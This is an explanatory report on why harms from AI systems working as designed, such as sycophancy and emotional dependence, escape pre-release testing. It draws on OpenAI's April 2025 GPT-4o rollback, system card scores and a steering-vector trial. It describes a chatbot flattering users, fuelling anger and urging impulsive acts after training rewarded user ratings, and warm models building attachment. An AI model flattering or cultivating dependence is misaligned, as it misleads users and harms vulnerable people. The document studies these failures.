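# Why harms from AI systems that work as designed escape pre-release testing

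## How does a harm from intended behaviour differ from a malfunction?

Some harms to users of artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from a malfunction, when a system does something its makers built it not to do. Others arise when the system does what its makers designed or trained it to do, such as agreeing with users, comforting them, holding their attention or doing their work for them. The two kinds of harm require different evidence, and a test that finds one can miss the other.

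Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a parent asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a small child, and the chatbot misplaces a decimal point and gives ten times the right dose. Anyone with a dosing table can see the mistake, and the chatbot's company would admit it at once. In the second case, a man who has just moved to a new city starts talking to a companion chatbot in the evenings. It is courteous, tells him nothing false or dangerous, and occasionally suggests that he call a friend. A reviewer could read the whole record and approve every reply. Yet after five months the man talks to it for three hours a night, turns down most invitations and sleeps badly when the service is offline.

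The dosing error is a malfunction, behaviour that departs from what the makers specified. The man's dependence is an intended-behaviour harm, which a system causes while doing what its makers designed or trained it to do, with no fault or misuse. Harm from misuse occurs when someone uses a system for a purpose its provider did not intend, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write letters to pensioners.

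The companion case is also a gradual harm, one that builds up over repeated use without any one output or event being clearly harmful. Gradual harm can also come from a malfunction, such as a small error in how a tutoring program explains fractions, and intended behaviour can do harm quickly, as when a photo app resurfaces old pictures as planned and hurts a widow in an afternoon. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) separates harms to people's emotional lives by timescale (a single turn of conversation, many turns, the long term) and gives the case of a teenager whom a recommendation algorithm funnelled into self-harm content. According to the paper, no single recommendation did the damage, and the system was optimising for the objective its makers had given it.

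### Three pathways and a formula

*R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design; Srivastava, 2026) proposes a risk-accounting procedure for deciding whether an organisation should deploy an AI system. It formally distinguishes three pathways to harm: failure, misuse and intended behaviour. The procedure examines a "configured system", written A, which is a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting. A "claim" about A is a boundary that an observer can check, for example that a server rejects every refund above a limit, whatever the model writes.

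For harm that passes through a failure, the expected loss is:

P(F | A) × P(H | F, A) × average severity of the harm

P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The formula multiplies the chance that the system fails (F), the chance that the failure gets past the safeguards and harms someone (H), and the average severity of the harm when it does. Suppose the dosing chatbot errs once in 10,000 answers, pharmacists and package labels catch 95% of errors, and an uncaught error causes ten days of illness. The expected loss is 0.0001 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.00005 days of illness per answer, or half a day per 10,000 answers.

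For harm from intended behaviour the formula is shorter:

E[L_N | A] = P(N | A) × E[S | N, A]

Here E is an average over many uses, N is the event that behaviour meeting every claim causes harm, and L_N is the resulting loss. P(N | A) is the probability of that event for system A in one unit of use. S is severity, in whatever unit suits the harm, and E[S | N, A] is its average over the cases where the harm occurs. The formula no longer has terms for failure or for safeguards that catch failures. If two in every hundred users of the companion chatbot lose thirty nights' sleep in a year because of it, the expected loss is 0.02 × 30, or 0.6 nights per user per year.

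Misuse risk has its own formula, which multiplies the chance that someone attempts misuse, the chance that the attempt succeeds against the controls, and the average severity of a success. Srivastava warns that the chance of an attempt changes, because would-be misusers respond to the system and its controls.

Srivastava lists a request, a session, a transaction and a decision as examples of a unit of use, but none of them fits the companion chatbot. Any one reply adds almost nothing to the man's dependence, so a tester who counts by reply or by session will record a figure near zero. The user-year used above is a better choice. The formula permits it, since it requires only a fixed unit and a stated period, but someone has to think of using it.

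A system can satisfy every claim and still cause harm, because a claim covers only what someone thought to write down. According to Srivastava, 2,995 independent trials without a failure let a tester state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Such a run on the companion chatbot would lower the estimate of P(F | A) but leave P(N | A) unchanged, because the replies that feed the man's dependence count as passes.

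Srivastava's worked example, an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds, has the same gap. After the company adds an independent check, a reviewer tries to force sixty over-limit refunds and none goes through, which puts the failure rate below 6% per attempt. The record contains no number for harm that the refund policy might do when the agent applies it correctly. Srivastava enters an "explicit abstention" instead, because no data on outcomes exist.

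That entry is more transparent than an unexplained zero, but it also shows the method's limit. The formula specifies what a tester should measure, but not how to measure it. Srivastava presents the framework as a specification that nobody has yet validated empirically. Even so, it treats intended behaviour separately, unlike an earlier model by Srivastava and Sah, which assumed that harm requires failure and so set this pathway to zero.

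### Older forms of the distinction

Car engineers, lawyers and pharmacologists all drew a similar line before chatbots existed, though not in quite the same place.

Car makers work with two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO (2022) added a companion standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers hazards that remain when a system has no such faults. For example, an automatic brake with no faults in its wiring or code can still stop the car for a shadow. ISO 21448 explains that it is needed because ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe.

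ISO 21448 traces these hazards to insufficient specification or insufficient performance. The dosing chatbot's code and hardware did not break, but its model was not accurate enough, which a car engineer would class as insufficient performance and handle under ISO 21448. Of the two causes, only insufficient specification resembles intended-behaviour harm as defined above. The road hazards also lead to an event that someone can date, such as a collision, whereas the companion chatbot's user has experienced no such event.

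American product law draws the distinction differently. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of case law, recognises manufacturing defects, design defects, and inadequate instructions or warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. With a design defect, every unit is built as intended but the design itself is flawed. The Restatement's test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk.

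The torts textbook Open Casebook points out that products can injure people while working exactly as they should, and gives the example of a driver who crashed into a bicycle shop in a car with no apparent fault. An injury alone therefore doesn't show that a design is defective. Someone has to compare the design with another that the maker could have chosen, and the same is true for a chatbot that comforts people.

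The closest parallel is in pharmacology. In 1977 Rawlins and Thompson divided adverse drug reactions into type A, which follow from a drug's expected action, and type B, which do not. Later researchers extended the scheme, and *Adverse Drug Reaction Trajectories in Older Adults* (Lauretani, Testa and colleagues, 2026) reviews the version now in common use. The last column below adds invented chatbot counterparts.

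| Type | How the reaction arises | Drug example | Possible chatbot counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, augmented | The expected effect, too strong for this patient | Bleeding with an anticoagulant | Comfort that an isolated user comes to need |
| B, bizarre | Unpredictable and unrelated to dose | Anaphylaxis after penicillin | A sudden abusive reply |
| C, chronic | Accumulates with long treatment | Suppressed adrenal hormones after corticosteroids | Writing skill that fades as the system does the writing |
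| D, delayed | Appears after a long interval | Tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movement | Trouble in a later course that builds on skipped work |
| E, end of treatment | Follows withdrawal | Withdrawal from benzodiazepines | Distress when a company retires a model |

A sixth class, type F, covers treatments that fail to work. The classes help doctors choose a response. According to Lauretani and colleagues, the response to type A is a lower dose and closer monitoring, to type B an immediate stop, and to type E a planned taper. Type A reactions are the most common kind in older patients and account for most of the preventable ones, so in medicine, at least, harm usually comes from the expected effect. Lauretani and colleagues also describe a scheme that classifies reactions by dose, time and susceptibility. Susceptibility can matter a great deal, since hospital patients above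 a modest threshold of frailty were twice as likely as others to suffer a reaction.

The comparison with drugs has weak points. Pharmacists measure doses in milligrams, but there is no agreed unit for how much agreement or comfort a chatbot gives. A chatbot's next reply also depends on what the user has just written, whereas a tablet's contents are fixed.

The nearest equivalent in AI policy comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) derives six mechanisms from reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases. Three involve an intention to harm: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The three without such an intention are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which arises when a system that works as intended is used in a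 setting it does not suit.

One of Hoffmann's examples of integration harm is Starbucks's scheduling software, which matched staff to predicted store traffic, as planned, and left workers with erratic hours and incomes. Another is ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system. In Chicago it led to about seventy police dispatches a day, and officers then reached emergency callers more slowly. Intended-behaviour harm differs from what Hoffmann calls "harm by design", which covers systems whose makers want the harm itself, such as weapons or apps that make fake nude images.

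Other schemes have no clear place for these harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks from widespread deployment, a list it describes as not exhaustive. One man's dependence on a chatbot that works as designed fits none of the three, because it involves no misuse or malfunction and would be just as real if he were the only customer. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, divides cases by whether the use matched the provider's purpose. Its "within purpose" class includes harm from errors, bias and design, so the dosing error and the dependence would receive the same code.

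### Intended by whom?

All of these schemes rely on the word "intended" without specifying whose intention counts. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), for instance, treats misalignment as a kind of malfunction and defines it as a deviation from what humans, including developers and deployers, intended. Developers and deployers can want different things, and so can departments within one company. There are at least three possible standards for what counts as intended.

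Whether a system behaves as intended can be judged against three standards. The first is the written specification, in which a provider sets out how its system should behave. The second is the behaviour that training rewarded. Developers train chatbots partly by scoring their replies, and the model shifts towards whatever scores well, whether or not anyone meant to encourage it. The third is what users want, though what a person wants tonight may differ from what the same person would choose when looking back over a year.

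A few questions are enough to classify most cases. If someone used the system for a purpose its provider did not intend, the case is misuse. Otherwise, the classification depends on whether the behaviour followed the written specification, whether training rewarded it, and whether the user wanted it at the time.

| Case | Within the specification? | Rewarded in training? | Wanted at the time? | Result |
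|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold dosing error | No | No | No | Malfunction |
| Flattery that the provider's rules forbid | No | Yes | Often | Malfunction by the document, intended behaviour by the training |
| Evening company that ends in dependence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Intended-behaviour harm |
| Stock warnings that put a worried patient off asking | Yes | Yes | No | Intended-behaviour harm that users may complain about |

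A tester learns something different from each answer. The specification determines whether the behaviour counts as a breach. The reward indicates whether the behaviour will be systematic, because behaviour that training favours will recur, unlike a slip. The user's wishes indicate whether complaints and ratings are likely to expose it. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o belongs in the mixed row because it flattered users, which broke the company's written rules but followed its reward signals.

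The first question, whether the case is misuse, can be the hardest to answer. Hoffmann classes a student having AI do their homework as non-malicious misuse. The codebook of *Whose Risks Count?* instead has coders look at how the provider presents the system's purpose, so the answer depends on the product. If a company sells a chatbot as help with any task, homework falls within its purpose, and the student's lost learning is an intended-behaviour harm. If a bank offers a chatbot for questions about accounts, using it for homework is misuse. Fewer uses of general-purpose products therefore count as misuse, because so little lies outside their purpose.

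### Does the distinction hold?

A sceptic may argue that no harm really comes from intended behaviour, because once a harm comes to light, someone can write a fuller specification that forbids it ("the chatbot must not make its users dependent") and call the harm a failure to meet it. ISO 21448 addresses the same point about cars. It acknowledges that one could interpret the insufficiencies it covers as systematic faults, but states that the measures against them are different.

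ISO's reply works for chatbots too. Someone has to suspect a harm before they can write a clause against it, and a tester working just before release has only the existing clauses. A new clause would make the harm count as a malfunction, but finding it would still take the same evidence. No one can check "must not make its users dependent" by reading a chatbot's replies, because dependence develops in people over months. The sceptic is right, though, that the distinction depends on the specification at a given date, so a harm can change category when a company rewrites its rules.

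Another objection is that this emphasis is wrong because so many AI products do not work. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) reviewed a repository of more than 800 cases and kept 283, dated 2012 to 2021, in which the technology failed and led to the reported harm. They cite Michigan's MIDAS algorithm, which falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. They argue that critics who worry about what AI does when it works often repeat the industry's sales pitch and overlook remedies that consumer law already provides for broken products.

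Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Raji and colleagues admit that functionality is hard to define. Defining it as fitness for intended use is incomplete because some intended uses are impossible. Definitions based on a vendor's performance claims may not address the real problem, and those based on stakeholder expectations cover almost every ethical concern. Raji and colleagues also count design specifications that do not suit the task as failures, so some of what they call failure would count here as harm from intended behaviour.

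Their collection cannot show what proportion of harms involve failure, because they selected cases for failure in the first place. Hoffmann's random sample of 200 incidents is better evidence. AI failures played a part in 89 of them, so failure was the most common mechanism but was absent from more than half of the incidents. That figure is still of little use for judging gradual harm. Hoffmann notes that the effects of AI companions on human relationships, or of overreliance on AI in education, rarely appear as individual incidents, and places them outside the study.

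Raji and colleagues' warning also applies to allegations of harm. Anyone who alleges that a chatbot is so engaging that it damages people assumes that it is that engaging, and this assumption needs evidence just as a sales claim does.

Others object that the term "safety" is already used too broadly. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from safety engineering, where safety usually means freedom from unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. In that field, harm to health has meant bodily injury or severe psychological damage. The paper describes how AI researchers have extended the term to different kinds of harm, including social injustice and human extinction, and to less severe harm, including harm to emotional wellbeing. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration stretched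 safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

Fearnley and Habli do not decide whether broadening the term "safety" is good or bad on balance. They caution that the word stops guiding anyone if everything is a safety issue, but they also think a broader term obliges people to name the harm they mean. Their caution partly applies to harm from intended behaviour. Ifländer and colleagues define emotional harm to include effects that the person concerned does not recognise as harmful, and a definition that broad is difficult for any study to refute. But the distinction between intended behaviour and malfunction concerns how a harm arises, not how severe it is. Bleeding from an anticoagulant is a type A reaction, and it can kill. The sensible response is to require a named outcome, such as nights of lost sleep or hours spent with friends, and a threshold fixed before the test begins.

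### What the distinction changes for a tester

A tester needs a specification, a set of inputs and a way of marking the outputs to find a malfunction. Pre-release evaluation, which covers any test of a model or product before it reaches the public, suits this work because a computer can mark thousands of outputs in hours. Finding an intended-behaviour harm that builds up slowly requires the tester to observe people over time and compare them with similar people who used something else or nothing. A company repairs a malfunction by restoring the behaviour it specified, but it may have to change an aim to remedy an intended-behaviour harm, which sometimes means giving up a feature that users like.

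The two behaviours that will matter most are sycophancy and emotional reliance. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when the facts do not warrant it. Emotional reliance is attachment to or dependence on an AI system that displaces other support or causes distress when access ends.

People who choose to spend their evenings with a chatbot may have been lonelier to begin with, so simply comparing them with other people can be misleading. A randomised trial addresses this by assigning people to conditions by chance, so that researchers can attribute later differences to the condition. In an A/B test, a company does the same within a product, giving two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing the results. These tests can be brief. To study longer-term effects, a company can keep a holdout group of users who stay on the old version, or go without a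 feature, for a long time.

The comparison has to last longer than the latency of the harm, which is the time between first exposure and the first measurable damage. The number of users it needs depends on how rare the harm is. Researchers often express rarity as the number needed to harm, which is how many people must use a system for one additional person to be harmed. If 3% of users become dependent on a new version and 2% on the old one, the difference is one person in a hundred, so the number needed to harm is 100.

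Testers rarely directly measure the outcome they care about. They rely on a proxy, an easily measured substitute for that outcome, such as a user's thumbs-up in place of benefit to the user.

Once a product is in use, evidence can also come from incidents, identifiable events in which an AI system contributed to harm. The dosing error could be reported as an incident, with a date and a transcript. The harm from the man's five months of evenings has no obvious date or offending message. It would come to light, if at all, through post-release monitoring, the systematic collection of evidence about a system's effects while people are using it.

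## What does pre-release testing check, and how did a harmful ChatGPT update pass it?

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot flatter its users, then withdrew it within days. The update had gone through the company's usual tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes those tests and explains why they did not stop the launch. OpenAI has the most at stake, but its account includes decisions that reflect badly on the company and specifies which results could hold back a release.

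### The layers of a release

For each major update to ChatGPT's model, OpenAI first trains a base model further to imitate good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, which shapes the model's replies with scores from several reward signals. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. Staff often test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one candidate for release. The candidate goes through the layers of testing below, described as they stood in April 2025.

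| Layer | What goes in | What testers score | Power to block a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | The model's answers, as a proxy for usefulness to users | No stated rule, but results counted in the decision |
| Expert spot checks | Free conversation between the model and OpenAI's own model designers | Whether replies feel helpful, respectful and true to the Model Spec | Advisory |
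| Safety evaluations | Mostly requests from malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Whether replies meet the company's safety bar | Yes |
| Frontier-risk checks (potentially frontier models only) | Tests of dangerous abilities, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons | Whether the release could enable severe harm | Yes, as part of the safety evaluations |
| Red teaming (frontier models and risky new products only) | Attacks by people inside and outside the company | Resistance to known harms, and any new risks | Carried weight in the final decision |
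| Small A/B tests | Ordinary use by a small number of real users | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Advisory, though decisive in April 2025 |

OpenAI does not say how long any layer of testing takes. Offline evaluations can finish in hours. The designers spend "significant time" with each model, and the A/B test could have lasted days or weeks. None of the measures OpenAI lists is an outcome in a user's life, such as sleep or time with friends.

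The last column matters most for intended-behaviour harm. According to OpenAI, the blocking evaluations focused mostly on "direct harms performed by a malicious user", which is misuse. The questions about suicide and health were a partial exception, since the person asking them is vulnerable and means no harm. OpenAI also tested for some malfunctions, including invented facts, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. A model that pleased its users too much could pass every blocking test.

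### The April 2025 update

The update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

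Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the honest reply wins narrowly, by 0.71 to 0.69. Now suppose that memory makes the flattery more personal and lifts its rating from 0.9 to 1.0. The flattering reply then wins by 0.72 to 0.71, and training begins to favour it. Neither change would have tipped the balance alone, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would have approved both. (OpenAI did find that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.)

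The candidate update did well in offline evaluations, and the A/B test suggested that the users who tried it liked it. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. Some of the expert testers were more worried about a change in tone and style, and a few reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI then had to weigh the update's good metrics against a few testers' negative impressions. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

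OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

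### Which tests could have caught it?

Offline evaluations could easily have caught the flattery, because it was visible in single replies. A tester can show the model a hopeless business plan, or a factual error stated with confidence, and count how often it responds with praise. Testing missed the problem because OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance and mirroring, but had not yet made either part of the decision to release.

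The safety evaluations were less suitable because a user who hopes to hear that a rash decision is wise is not asking for anything forbidden. The health questions might have exposed a model that praised a patient's plan to stop treatment, if the graders counted agreement as a failure. Red teamers may never have examined the update, because OpenAI reserved them for frontier models and risky new products and expected this change to be fairly subtle.

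The spot checks came closest to catching the problem. People who talk to a model for hours can react to a pattern that isn't on any checklist, and some of OpenAI's designers did. But no threshold determined when their impressions should block a release, and the quantitative results all favored release. Designers are also a poor sample of the people at risk, because someone who evaluates chatbots for a living is unlikely to come to depend on one during a week of testing.

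The A/B test involved real users with real problems, but it measured the wrong things. Its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just started using the same kind of rating as a reward signal in training. A good result therefore partly showed that the model had learned to get good ratings. If the model's flattery had led someone to quit a job on impulse, that person might well have given it a thumbs-up, and the test would have counted that as a success. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

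Averages can also hide harm to a small group. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) later estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In an A/B group of 10,000 people, that would be about fifteen. Even if all fifteen ended up much worse off, the group's average rating would barely change.

### A bug, or a warning about slower changes?

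The episode can be read as an ordinary bug. The behaviour broke OpenAI's written rules, and the company traced it to a particular update and began removing the fault four days after the release started. Software companies routinely ship faults and repair them. On this reading, the remedy is to add the missing test, and the early monitoring after release worked.

On another reading, OpenAI noticed the problem because the change was large and reached everyone within two days, so users could compare Friday's ChatGPT with Wednesday's. Suppose the same shift had come in five small steps, one with each of the five major updates that OpenAI had made to GPT-4o since May 2024. If A/B tests had compared each version only with the one before it, each would have looked slightly more likeable. Testers might have noticed nothing, and users would have had no sudden change to complain about.

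That sequence is hypothetical, and the April episode doesn't show that it would have escaped notice. A determined analyst could compare the newest model with one from a year earlier, and a fixed test of sycophancy would detect even a slow rise. But the release process included no such test. OpenAI also said in its first explanation that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, which is further reason to think a slow rise could have gone unnoticed.

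Whether the flattery was a bug depends on whether it is judged by OpenAI's written rules or by what training rewarded. The quick recovery is evidence that sudden, obvious changes can be detected, but not that subtler or slower ones can. It is also weak evidence about harm, because OpenAI withdrew the update over the model's behavior, and its account does not include any measurement of how four or five days of flattery affected people.

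### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and planned an extra "alpha" phase in some cases, in which volunteers would try a model and comment before launch. It also acknowledged that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

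OpenAI made a second change in October. It had long tested its models on suicide and self-harm, and it now added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania, to the baseline safety tests for future models. In the documentation for the next release, GPT-5.1, OpenAI confirmed that both additions had become part of its review before deployment.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores for two versions of ChatGPT's default model. A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests. Each score is the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's policy, so a perfect score is 1.

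| Test | Version of 15 August 2025 | Version of 3 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health: delusions, psychosis, mania (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Self-harm, intent (existing) | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions (existing) | 0.805 | 0.890 |

The new tests did not exist when the August version launched, so OpenAI ran them on it afterwards. That version was the default for seven weeks, much longer than the flattering GPT-4o, and no release test had measured its weak behaviour. The low scores are weaker evidence of that behaviour than they look, because OpenAI built the test sets from difficult cases that its existing models were handling badly. A low starting score was almost guaranteed, and a score of 0.507 does not mean that half of all ordinary conversations went wrong. OpenAI also knew of this gap in its tests, since it had written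 at the launch of GPT-5 that it was working on better benchmarks for emotional distress.

Other measurements also show gains, but smaller ones. On the emotional reliance set, the share of failing replies fell from 49.3% to 2.4%, a drop of about 95%. OpenAI estimated a drop of about 80% in recent real traffic. Mental health clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on 507 difficult replies found 42% fewer undesirable ones. The three figures are not directly comparable because their baselines differ. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across subjects, so it is uncertain what a perfect score would mean.

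A more basic limit is that all these scores are based only on the model's replies. In the automated tests, the model answers in a prepared conversation and a second model marks the answer against the policy. No user takes part, so the tests can't measure whether people become more or less dependent on the model. The companion chatbot described earlier could score close to 1 while its user withdrew from everyone he knew.

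In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes that they prefer talking to AI over talking to real people. In the improved reply, the chatbot warmly explains that it should add to human company and not replace it, then asks what makes these conversations feel easier. A grader has good reason to pass this reply, but the closing question also invites another message. Only a study of users could show whether such replies lead people back to their friends or keep them talking to the chatbot.

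### What the 2026 system cards cover

Tests of user wellbeing are now routine at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm that use simulated users in extended conversations. It also describes separate tests for users under 18, for whom OpenAI sets a stricter standard on emotional reliance, under which the model should not present itself as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all of these tests.

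A worse test score does not necessarily stop a launch. OpenAI's card of 7 October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes the tests for users under 18. On emotional reliance, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.734, down from 0.927 for the model it replaced, according to *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). The failure rate on these difficult cases therefore rose from about 7% to about 27%. OpenAI began giving Luna to users of the free service on 8 October. The company may have had good reasons, such as extra safeguards around the model or gains elsewhere. Even so, a model evidently does not have to reach a set score on every test in the baseline set before release.

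Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had mixed results too. Its published work on user wellbeing focuses on sycophancy and on conversations about suicide and self-harm. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt on its own site, claude.ai, had largely fixed the problem. That kind of fix does not reach people who use the model through another company's app with a different prompt. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5, released in July, comparable to Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing. In September it described Claude Mythos 5.1's results as mixed across a standard set of evaluations that includes user wellbeing.

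Google's main safety document, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), addresses severe risks from its models' most powerful capabilities. It complements the company's other responsibility practices, where any test for flattery or dependence would belong. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) assesses safety along two axes, malicious use and loss of control, neither of which covers a lonely user who grows attached to a well-behaved chatbot. It also includes checks on dangerous capabilities, including harmful manipulation.

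Outside testers have filled part of the gap, including for Google's models. Transluce, a research group that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled in less clear situations, such as role-play or creative writing about suicide.

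Transluce's tests cover suicidal thinking, psychosis and mania, and other testers have chosen similar subjects. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most evaluations of AI in mental health have focused on emergencies. The benchmark, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts, extends testing to everyday matters such as stress and difficult relationships. It appears in later system cards, including OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The wider coverage brings the tests closer to the conversations in which gradual harm would develop, but the benchmark still evaluates only the model's responses.

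### How long do testers have?

Published dates give only a rough idea of how long testing takes. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company spent "multiple weeks" finding weaknesses and strengthening the system against real-world attacks. This work mainly addressed misuse. For an earlier model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says nearly 200 early-access partners tried the model on real tasks and gave feedback before release.

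GPT-5.6 also had a limited preview. On 26 June, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request and published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The full *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed thirteen days later, on 9 July. That is long enough for partners to find a security flaw or a strange tone, but the man with the companion chatbot took five months to reach three hours a night, and he might have seemed fine after thirteen days.

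Developers also replace models quickly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists safety results for GPT-6 Luna published on 22 September 2026, and for updated versions on 7 and 29 October. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the successor to GPT-6 Astra, came 75 days after Astra's own card. A five-month trial that began on Astra's release day would have ended more than two months after Astra stopped being the newest model. The findings could still inform later models, which may share much of the same training, but they would arrive too late for the decision to release Astra.

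## What do weeks of use reveal that a single session does not?

Over weeks or months of use, an effect on a person can build up, wear off, start late or appear only when the person stops using the system. Researchers need a different measurement to catch each.

Harm can accumulate a little with each use. Suppose each evening the man in the new city spends with the companion chatbot permanently reduces the time he spends with other people by one minute a day. A tester who watches him for one evening, or even a week, would find nothing to report. After 150 evenings, he spends two and a half fewer hours a day with other people. Only repeated measurements would show the loss as it grows.

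Habituation weakens a response as the experience repeats, the way people stop noticing a new ringtone. Chatbot tests usually measure enjoyment, so when users habituate, a first session overstates how much they will enjoy the chatbot later. A harm that came with the enjoyment can also remain after the enjoyment has gone.

Delayed harms are harder to detect because nothing measurable happens at first. The man's friends might keep inviting him for months before they give up, and only a late follow-up would find the change. Distress when use ends can't be observed while the service keeps running. To detect it, someone has to withdraw the service, or wait for an outage, and ask people how they feel. Drugs produce similar patterns, which doctors know as tolerance and as the type C, D and E reactions described earlier.

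### A chatbot with a dial for warmth

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but people who gamble or use drugs can keep doing so while enjoying it less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether weeks of conversation with a friendly chatbot produce a mild version of this pattern.

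They first needed a way to vary how strongly a model seeks a relationship with its user. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. The researchers trained one extra list of numbers, a steering vector, on about 16,000 examples that each paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then added it to the activations at one middle layer of Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internals anyone can download and alter:

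h′ = h + λv

Here h is the original activations, v is the steering vector, and λ (lambda) sets the strength and direction of the steering. At λ = 1, the model jokes, claims to have its own feelings and experiences, and acts as if it were invested in the user. At λ = −1 it is cold and formal, and at 0 it behaves as Llama normally would. The trial used five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can persuade a model to drop it. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different manner midway, models that relied on prompts shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

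The warmth dial also affects sycophancy. On a sycophancy test, the model's score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, settings slightly beyond those in the trial. Some of the effects below may therefore come from sycophancy rather than warmth.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults, who matched the census on age, gender and race, signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed their emotional and personal lives or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference. In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered further questions a month later.

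### Liking fades while attachment grows

After every conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100. In the first session they rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold, relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0), but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Boredom with the warm versions explains only about half of this change, because ratings of the cold versions also rose. From the first session to the twentieth, warm versions lost about 3.2 points (0.17 a session) and cold versions gained about 3.6 (0.19 a session). Helpfulness ratings barely differed between the two at any stage.

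A company that compared the two versions on first impressions would therefore have overestimated the warm version's later advantage almost threefold. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on preferences from single interactions, when warmth appeals most.

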